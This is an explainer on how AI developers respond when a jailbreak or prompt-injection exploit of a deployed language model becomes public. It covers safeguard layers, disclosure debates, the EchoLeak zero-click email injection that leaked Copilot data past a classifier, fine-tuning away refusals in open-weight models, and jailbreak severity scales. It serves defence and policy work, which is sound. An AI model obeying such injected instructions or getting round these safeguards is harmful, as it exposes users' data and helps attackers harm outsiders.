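# Incident response for deployed language models after a new exploit becomes public

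## What a developer faces when an exploit becomes public

Incident response is the work an organisation does from when it learns that a computer system has failed or come under attack until it is satisfied that it has dealt with the problem. Security teams have done this for decades with ordinary software, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, brought a new kind of incident. Someone finds an unusual way of wording a request that gets the model to give help its developer meant it to withhold, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If the finder publishes the technique, anyone can copy it. The developer then has hours to decide whether to change the system, restrict access to it or leave it alone, usually before it knows how widely the technique works.

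### Where the safeguards sit

Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that the developer keeps the model's weights (the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine its behaviour) on servers it controls. People use the model through an app or website, and other companies' software connects to it through an API, an interface for sending requests automatically. Every request and answer passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can put safeguards (anything meant to stop the model from giving harmful help) at several points along the path.

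One safeguard is the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests, which works much better in some models than in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for a fixed set of hostile prompts, tried on each model with the other safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cybersecurity prompts and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 91.5%. For high-risk biology, the figures were 5.8% and 97.3%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier models, though half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

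A developer can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every conversation, without retraining the model. OpenAI puts its rules on when the model must ask a user to confirm an action in the system message, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cites the ability to update rules rapidly as one benefit of this approach. Anthropic also changes instructions in the middle of a conversation. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its systems can automatically add a warning to the system prompt if they detect a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. But a system prompt is only more text, and the model may not follow it.

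Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems outside the model that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. OpenAI runs them in two tiers. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether to block the answer. For some of its stronger models, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal signals as it writes and can pause an answer partway through. On a deliberately difficult test set, the system around GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

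Classifiers also produce false positives, where they block harmless requests. Anthropic accepts some of these on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary is still some distance from anything dangerous.

The remaining safeguards act after the fact. Anthropic summarizes individual conversations and searches the summaries for activity that looks harmful only in aggregate. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, its automated systems flag accounts for closer review, and the company can move an account to stricter settings, suspend it or ban it. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool, because people defending computer systems make many of the same requests as people attacking them. A ban can also affect bystanders,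 because one API customer may serve thousands of people, so OpenAI lets such customers label their traffic by end user.

Anthropic calls this stacking of imperfect measures defence in depth. It works only to the extent that the layers fail independently, which is why OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. With several layers in place, a public claim to have broken a model may not show which of them failed. The technique may have got past the model's training but been blocked by a classifier, or it may have got past everything except the log review a day later.

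### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few specific behaviours. The difference matters for the response because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak soon gets stuck, since each further step may need a new technique.

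Developers and policy researchers classify jailbreaks differently. OpenAI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each, so a technique that works only in cybersecurity can qualify. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, grades jailbreaks by breadth: one prompt, many prompts within a domain, or many across several domains. Anthropic also has a class for minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin. In June 2026, its model Claude Fable 5 was suspended because of a technique that Anthropic classed as minor, while US officials treated the matter as serious enough for export controls.

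Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI considers it likely that every model has some universal jailbreaks. Both companies aim to make jailbreaks hard to find.

Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though the two names are often confused, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) has complained. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas a prompt injection comes from text that a third party wrote and the model reads while working for an innocent user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. David C argues that there may never be a complete cure, because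 a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and does not keep instructions apart from data as a database can.

The terms still overlap. OpenAI calls the recruiter's case an "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for a user's own attempts to override the developer's instructions, which comes close to jailbreaking. For someone handling an incident, the important distinction is who the victim is. Banning the user makes sense after a jailbreak but is pointless after an indirect injection. There, the damage comes from what the model can do on the user's behalf, such as sending mail or opening files, so the useful quick measure is to remove those powers. David C favors a simple rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

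### The stages of a response

A full response has eight stages: notice the exploit, reproduce it, rate its severity, contain it, fix it, verify the fix, tell others, and review what happened. The stages overlap, and the people involved know least at the start, when they have to make the most urgent decisions.

An exploit can be hard to notice because ordinary security monitoring does not look for odd changes in a model's answers or a sudden rise in user complaints. Microsoft warns in its security blog that a company may first hear of an incident from social media. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions a round-the-clock rapid-response programme, and in June 2026 Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. When a developer first learns of an exploit, it does not know how long the technique has been in circulation or who has used it. It might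 find out from logs, but many AI services keep few of them for privacy reasons.

Next the developer has to reproduce the exploit. Unlike ordinary software, a model can respond differently to the same input because its output depends partly on chance, so a prompt that drew a harmful answer yesterday may draw a refusal today. A single failed attempt therefore does not disprove a report, and a single success gives little idea of how often the technique works. For this reason, OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit the full record of an attack, which contains much more than a screenshot on social media. CNAS also recommends testing variants of the technique and testing it on other companies' models.

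To rate an exploit, the developer judges how much harm the technique makes possible. This depends on what an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the technique unlocks, how much skill it takes to use, and how many people have it. The number of tasks is the hardest to establish early on, because the report covers only what the finder tried. Anthropic wrote on June 30, 2026 that the industry had no agreed way to describe severity. The following month, the company published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

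Containment is a quick, often crude measure that limits harm until a fix is ready. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends having at least one such measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes, without waiting to find the cause. Anthropic proposes to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks once it has confirmed their severity. Microsoft is writing for AI products in general, where switching off one feature may inconvenience few people. Withdrawing a leading model interrupts the work of many customers. That is a reason to rate the severity first if the rating takes an hour or two, but containing the exploit first looks better if the rating takes days.

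A fix is a lasting change that stops a technique and, ideally, its variants. The developer often does not know exactly what to fix, because there is no faulty line of code to find and the behaviour may come from a combination of training data, later adjustments and the user's own text. Microsoft advises teams to expect the investigation to narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, and not to wait for certainty before acting.

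The developer has to verify that the technique and its variants now fail and that harmless requests still get through. A single passed test can't establish either, and Microsoft calls for a watch period after each stage, with criteria set in advance for ending it. Confirming that variants fail is the difficult part. Before the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

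The developer must also decide whom to tell and how much to disclose. Customers need to know why their requests have started to fail. Other developers may have the same weakness, and governments may want to test the fix. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response. Hiding the original technique achieves little once the exploit is public, but details of the fix can still help someone get around it. Partly for this reason, OpenAI publishes a summary of its safeguards report and keeps the full version internal.

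In the review, the developer turns the old exploit into a test. OpenAI reran earlier jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards and found no material regressions. Microsoft also recommends that companies rehearse an AI incident at least once a year and look after the responders, who may have spent days reading disturbing material.

### What works in minutes, days and weeks

Measures differ greatly in speed, and the fast ones tend to be the crude ones. The times below are approximate.

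| Measure | Time to take effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block known prompts | Minutes to an hour | Attackers reword them |
| Switch off a feature or restrict access | Minutes to an hour | Harmless users lose it too |
| Suspend accounts | Minutes, once identified | Misses anyone not yet identified |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The model may not follow it |
| Extend filters to related variants | About a day | More false positives |
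| Retrain a safety classifier | Days to weeks | Needs careful testing in both directions |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Often arrives only with the next release |

Microsoft considers blocklists necessary in the first hour but ineffective as a permanent solution, because attackers adapt. A classifier can recognise a whole family of requests, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* stresses that reducing missed attacks and false positives together takes a lot of repeated tuning. Anthropic announced a retrained classifier eighteen days after it suspended Fable 5, but it also held talks with the US government during that period, so the training itself may have taken less time. The improvement in the model's own refusals, from 59% to 91.5%, reached users in a new model, and the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are eight weeks apart.

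### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machine. Most of the measures above are unavailable for these open-weight models. Such a copy sends nothing through the developer's servers, so the developer cannot add a classifier, change the system prompt or ban the user. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), central monitoring of these models is generally impossible. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still add safeguards, but only for its own customers.

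The trained refusals do come with the weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Researchers have tried to make models resist this. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work that undid such protections with fewer than 100 training examples, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that one leading family of methods withstands at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that even fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken safeguards.

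*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's observation that no one can roll back every copy of a model after its weights become public. The developer can release a corrected version, and careful users will switch to it, but an attacker will keep the old one. The important decisions therefore come before release, and the Singapore Consensus recommends assessing a model's worst case assuming that someone will fine-tune it for harm.

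Developers of hosted models also have to consider open-weight models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that attackers may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models without the closed model's developer noticing. According to the Singapore Consensus, the best open-weight models trail the leading hosted ones by only several months. Restricting a hosted model may therefore keep a dangerous ability out of reach for only months.

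### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on these choices, and each has a weakness. Software security offers long experience with published flaws, but an older analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws are often only partial fixes that cost money or reduce performance. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of one fix, though often under simpler conditions than a live service. Red-team tests, in which people or programs attack a system with permission, can show that a weakness exists but not that none remain. Case reports mostly come from companies and governments with an interest in how the incident is portrayed. Reviews of reporting channels rely largely on published policies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods, examined those of 264 AI vendors, but a policy is only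 a promise about how a company will treat a report. Written plans and laws have the same limitation, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current response practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and lists operationally tested playbooks among the things still to be built.

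## What carries over from handling software vulnerabilities, and what does not

Most proposals for handling jailbreaks borrow from software security. According to Professional Security, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute started from the Centre's existing toolkit for software flaws when they drafted principles for programmes that collect reports of jailbreaks. The analogy may hold for some steps of the software procedure and fail for others, and it is most doubtful for steps that depend on a patch.

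### From private report to public advisory

The standard procedure for software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The first report normally goes to the vendor, the company or group that maintains the software. If the vendor ignores it, or the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken such reports since 1988.

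CERT/CC's staff check the report, and may decline it if the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept it, they try to contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt. Until then the flaw is under embargo, meaning those who know about it keep it private. The vendor writes a patch, and CERT/CC helps test it and warn "downstream" vendors, whose products inherit the flaw. A week or two before publication, the vendor and the finder can comment on a draft. Then they publish advisories that explain the problem and how to get the patch. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes whether or not a patch exists, so a vendor can't delay publication by staying silent.

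The flaw also gets a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describe as a voluntary, international effort. Many vendors number the flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC can assign a number where no vendor does. AI companies also take part. Under its *CVE Assignment Policy*, OpenAI lists its confirmed CVEs on a public page. A company that reads about a flaw in the news can use the shared number to check whether its own software has that exact flaw.

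Most flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. NIST, the US standards agency, stresses in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS does not measure risk. The basic score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed to them. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines, in favour of a decision framework called SSVC. Anthropic modelled its jailbreak scale, CJS, on CVSS, so CJS scores could also fail to reflect risk. The same technique may do far more harm in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

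### The dispute over publishing details

Coordinated disclosure came out of a long dispute, and the arguments on each side also apply to jailbreaks. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) defended full disclosure, the practice of publishing every detail of a flaw. Secrecy protects users only if attackers can't find flaws by themselves and vendors spend money on fixing flaws nobody has heard of. Schneier thought both assumptions were false. A flaw hurts a product's users much more than its maker, so the maker treats it as a publicity problem. Schneier wrote that companies ignored private reports, called flaws theoretical when researchers announced them without details, and started fixing them only after researchers published everything. He was willing to give vendors advance notice, but thought this would work only while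 they feared publication.

Scott Culp, manager of Microsoft's security response centre, argued the opposite in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), after a year in which worms such as Code Red and Nimda had done billions of dollars of damage. Researchers had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting every flaw the worms used, and some of the worms' code was identical to the published code. Publication had not led users to protect themselves either, as few had installed the patches, some of which had been available for as much as a year. Culp wanted researchers to publish what a flaw affects and how to guard against it but leave out the instructions for exploiting it, since an administrator can apply a patch without knowing how the attack works.

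CERT/CC's position lies between these. It thinks 45 days is already a hard deadline for a large organisation to meet, and that announcing flaws earlier, with no sign that attackers are using them, may endanger the public. But it does not wait indefinitely for a fix. In its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible route to publication often feel they must publish on their own to pressure the vendor.

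Schneier's economic argument looks stronger for jailbreaks than for software. A software flaw at least harms the vendor's customers, who can take their business elsewhere. The victim of a jailbreak is usually an outsider, such as the target of a cyberattack, while the customer who used it got what they wanted. There are also signs that AI developers neglect reports as software vendors once did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

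On the other hand, Schneier also valued full disclosure because it lets people assess and protect their own security. That benefit is small for language models, because the likely target of an attack has no control over someone else's chatbot. Culp's objection to recipes is also stronger here. When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule in 2000, Government Technology reported that it would continue to withhold exploits, the working code that shows how to use a flaw. It could withhold them because an advisory can name a faulty component without including an attack on it, but a jailbreak description precise enough for others to test is often the attack itself.

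### Embargoes are getting shorter

An embargo makes sense if the secret is likely to last. In software this became doubtful during 2026, because AI models now find flaws so quickly. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and another 30 for the patch to reach users. In November it dropped the extra 30 days, and it will cut the main period to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that several parties are now more likely to find the same flaw, and that attackers can work out an exploit from a patch almost at once. From January 2027, Anthropic will also shorten the period it allows for fixing flaws it reports in other organisations' software, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure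 policy timelines* (2026) cites a rising rate of rediscovery.

Even very short embargoes can fail. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on five days of secrecy with Linux distributors. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Handling reports privately is also a lot of work. Stanley, who coordinates reports for large open-source projects, described their processes as "bursting at the seams" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026).

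Jailbreaks may be even easier to rediscover, at least in some models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. When a model has that many jailbreaks, keeping one private does little to protect it. A long embargo makes more sense for a model where the same search finds almost none.

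Once an exploit is public, the technique itself can no longer be embargoed, and software policies treat this as a special case. Project Zero may publish details once others have done so, and Anthropic allows only seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Advice on protection without a patch is more useful here. Silvanovich urges vendors to plan for the imminent disclosure of a serious flaw, and mentions that some now temporarily disable part of a program while they work on a fix. The equivalent for a language model is to switch off a feature or restrict access. Some things are still worth keeping private after a jailbreak leaks, including unpublished variants and the dangerous answers it produced.

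### EchoLeak, a flaw that fitted the process

The ordinary procedure for software vulnerabilities works well for some flaws in AI products. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs privately told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, was an indirect prompt injection. An outsider could get Copilot to leak private data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

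Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a CVSS score of 9.3. Microsoft fixed it on its side, so customers had nothing to install, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use.

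The EchoLeak case involved one vendor, one product and an obvious kind of victim. It was also a breach of confidentiality, and the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Above all, the attack needed three things at once. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, lists them as access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the leak, even if the model still can't recognise a malicious instruction. This is more reliable than improving detection. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, found that the attack had evaded the classifier Microsoft built to catch prompt injections.

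Still, the embargo was long. A 90-day limit would have expired by the start of May at the latest, and a 30-day limit by early March, well before the patch was ready. Willison also notes that the same pattern had already appeared in a dozen other products, so the CVE number covered one instance of a recurring design mistake.

EchoLeak may be fairly typical of the AI flaws that reach the CVE catalogue. The CVE programme's AI working group believes most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, according to CVE Board minutes. The group has drafted guidance on when a flaw in an AI system should get a CVE number.

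### Where the analogy breaks down

Jailbreaks fit poorly in the CVE catalogue. The user gets a forbidden answer, but the developer's data and servers may be untouched, so a jailbreak may cause none of the three harms in the CVE definition. It is also unclear what a CVE number would refer to. An entry normally describes a defect in particular versions of a product. A model has no faulty line of code to point to, though its flaws can still be easy to exploit, as CSET notes. Two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness or two separate ones, and the developer may have no good way to tell which.

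A fix for a jailbreak also differs from a software patch because it lowers the technique's success rate, whereas a sound patch makes the input that triggered the flaw fail every time. Anthropic's retrained classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, confirmed. If exactly 1% of attempts still succeeded and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that monitors accounts can ban someone long before the hundredth try. The value of the fix therefore depends partly on the other safeguards around it, which is rarely true of a software patch.

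Vendors and researchers also argue over whether software vulnerabilities are fixed, so the contrast with jailbreaks is one of degree. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often has to contact a vendor several times about a single report to settle this. Its new policy avoids the problem by publishing on a set date, whether or not the vulnerability is fixed. A set date might suit jailbreaks too, because "fixed" is not clearly defined for them, but a technique might still work fairly often when the date arrives.

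Variants are easy to make because rewording a prompt takes seconds and no programming skill. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The newsletter concludes that jailbreaks are permanent and that developers should manage them as they manage software flaws. That seems right, and Culp said much the same of bugs in 2001. But the proof establishes only that some way through always exists, not how long an attacker would need to find one or how much help they would get, and a developer can influence both.

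A jailbreak, like a software flaw, may affect products from many companies. Software flaws usually do so because the products share code or follow the same standard, which helps a coordinator trace who is affected. Language models from different companies can be vulnerable to the same jailbreak without sharing any code, so someone has to test each one. CERT/CC's practice of giving early warning to trusted parties who could contribute to a solution is useful here, since these often include vendors whose products are not vulnerable. In 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models. The confidentiality terms of a company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, can leave it unclear whether a finder may tell a second company.

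The last difference is that the evidence for a jailbreak can itself be dangerous. A researcher can prove that a software flaw is real with a harmless demonstration, such as making the program open a calculator. To prove that a jailbreak gives real help with a biological weapon, the finder has to show the help. That text remains dangerous after the developer fixes the model, whereas an exploit for patched software threatens only people who have not updated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore suggest keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, while allowing finders to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Outsiders would then be unable to check most claims, which is the situation Schneier warned about. To address this, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that grades reports and publishes statistics on how common jailbreaks are and how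 quickly each company fixes them.

### One update reaches everyone

The developer of a hosted model has a large advantage over most software vendors because it installs its own fixes. CERT/CC's guide to disclosure distinguishes the vendor, who makes the product, from the deployer, who has to install the patch, and notes that a cloud provider may be both, as the developer of a hosted model is. The developer's customers can't leave a fix uninstalled for a year, as the worms' victims did. Attackers also get no patch file to reverse-engineer, though they can send prompts to the updated system and look for changes.

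An embargo can be shorter for a hosted model than for software. Part of a software embargo gives users time to install the patch, which was the purpose of Project Zero's extra 30 days. Users of a hosted model don't have to install anything, so once the fix is live and has passed its tests, the developer has little reason to delay a general account of what happened, unless other companies' models are still exposed.

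A company can try a software patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere, but a hasty change to a safety classifier can block legitimate work for every customer at once. The developer can limit this by releasing the change in stages, but this leaves some users on the weaker version for longer. Neither a fast nor a staged release helps with open-weight models, because old copies remain in use, as unpatched software does.

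### Google's case for keeping jailbreaks separate

Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme for flaws in its AI products because of these differences. It said it did not consider such a programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The programme launched in October 2025 and pays up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what qualifies, including attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters.

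Google wants people to report harmful answers through the feedback buttons in its products. Two of its security executives explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) that the buttons capture details such as the model version and the user's context, which staff need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fixing a jailbreak need not take long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback tools, but received no acknowledgement and found no way to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer. They write that in August 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

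The two sides are partly talking about different safeguards. Google is describing changes to the model's training, which do take weeks or months. To block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples, a developer can update a classifier much sooner. Google may well be right about the lasting fix, but that is a weak reason for having no direct channel. A developer also needs to hear about a serious technique in time to contain it, which requires the method and someone to contact with questions. The point about metadata is fair, but a well-designed report form could ask for the same details.

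### A standard report and a shared route

The best-known attempt to adapt the software procedure, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, March 2025), includes a form of this kind. Its large group of contributors came from software security, machine learning, law and policy. The paper uses "flaw" more broadly than security teams use "vulnerability", to include jailbreaks and other unwanted behaviour that involves no break-in.

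Their first proposal is a standard flaw report, together with rules of engagement for researchers. The report would identify the system and its version, describe the flaw and the conditions under which it appears, and name the policy it violates. It would also estimate how severe the flaw is, who might be affected, and how common it is, which is useful because the system's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A standard form would make it easier for a developer to reproduce flaws and rank reports, and for a finder to send the same report to several companies.

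They also want developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and to promise legal protection to researchers who act in good faith. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the AI vendors they studied had no reporting channel. The third proposal is a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone it concerns, including other developers and companies that build on the affected models. This resembles CERT/CC's work with downstream vendors. The proposal's main argument for the centre is that jailbreaks and other flaws can transfer between providers' systems.

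Of the three, shared routing addresses the difference from software that a single developer can do least about. But it also gives more people a working technique, and software embargoes are already leaking. A centre could reduce the risk of a leak by first sending other developers only the affected domain and the general class of technique, then releasing the full prompts to those who agree to test them. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, but FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond.

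## Proposed scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is

A developer that invites jailbreak reports soon receives more than it can treat as emergencies. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) reports that 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, receives hundreds of submissions a month. Most may not matter much. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones, and it classed every jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because its classifiers block many harmless requests as a safety margin, which creates more ways to get past them without reaching anything dangerous.

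Retraining a classifier for every new jailbreak technique would also make a model steadily worse for programmers, often to stop something that gave attackers very little. The classifier that Anthropic retrained in June flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A shared scale might also help developers and governments agree on when to act, which they failed to do over Fable 5 in June.

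### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after working on it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In late November, Anthropic still described the scale on its web page as an early draft. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

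Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit kits and weaker AI models. Anthropic gives the top score, 4, to jailbreaks that produce expert-level output or greatly speed up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. A jailbreak scores lower if it helps only novices, or if its output is often wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however much attention it has received.

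Breadth measures how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into an attack. A prompt that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Hacking expertise is rated under capability gain, so a jailbreak can score high on one axis and low on the other.

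Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public, or effectively public because it is so easy to find. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) places techniques that a standard red-team effort would find between these two scores.

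The rater then adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. This suits expected harm, which is more like a product (the harm from each use times the number of uses) than a sum. But if attackers gain nothing, the product is zero, while a sum still includes the other scores. Ending the scoring at zero capability gain fixes this, but it makes the result depend heavily on whether the rater sees a slight gain or none, because a jailbreak with a very slight gain keeps all the points it earns for being public, broad and easy to use.

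The total sets a minimum level, which raters may raise if they think the formula understates the danger but may never lower. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it: one output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is possible in the near term, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed ones. A technique that scores zero for breadth might still produce one dangerous output, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The ban on lowering the level makes it harder for a developer to understate a jailbreak's severity, but it protects less if the developer also chooses the four scores.

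None of the CJS axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak, and neither does the basic CVSS score for software flaws. Yet Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A rater would have to account for such use by raising the level.

Mitchell describes two of the examples Anthropic published with the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A jailbreak that yields only a tutorial-style example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0.

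### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's most detailed example uses Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable, and the flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10.

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could find the flaw, because the capability gain would have been large. Today the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the same behavior would add no capability and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0. Log4Shell's CVSS score remains 10 because CVSS rates the flaw, whereas CJS rates what the jailbroken model adds to what attackers could already do.

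This seems the right thing to measure when deciding whether to restrict a model, since blocking a model from finding what every scanner finds protects nobody. But it means a CJS rating goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes a similar point about risk thresholds, noting that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading hosted ones, so a jailbreak could drop from severe to informational within a year even if nobody fixes it. Someone would have to keep re-rating old jailbreaks, and Anthropic's draft has no schedule for this.

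The baseline includes other companies' models. If several developers' models will all help with some harmful task, each developer can correctly say that its own model adds nothing, and no jailbreak for that task will rate above zero anywhere. That conclusion is reasonable for any single developer, but it lets the least careful company set the standard for all the others. Anthropic replies that, at least for finding vulnerabilities, defenders benefit more than attackers when a capability is widely available, because defenders learn what to fix. That argument is much weaker for writing malware.

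A developer can also change what counts as a jailbreak. Fable 5 blocked many requests to look for vulnerabilities. Its successor, Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users look for them in source code, so some techniques that bypassed safeguards in July would now be unnecessary.

### The CNAS axes and 0DIN's score

CNAS proposed four axes in late June, a few days before Anthropic published its draft. Universality measures how broadly a jailbreak works, from a single prompt to several domains. Depth measures whether it works only in a single exchange, over a longer conversation, or while the model works as an agent on a long task. Unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting content is, from mild or already available material to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, from one sophisticated team to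 anyone who can copy a published prompt.

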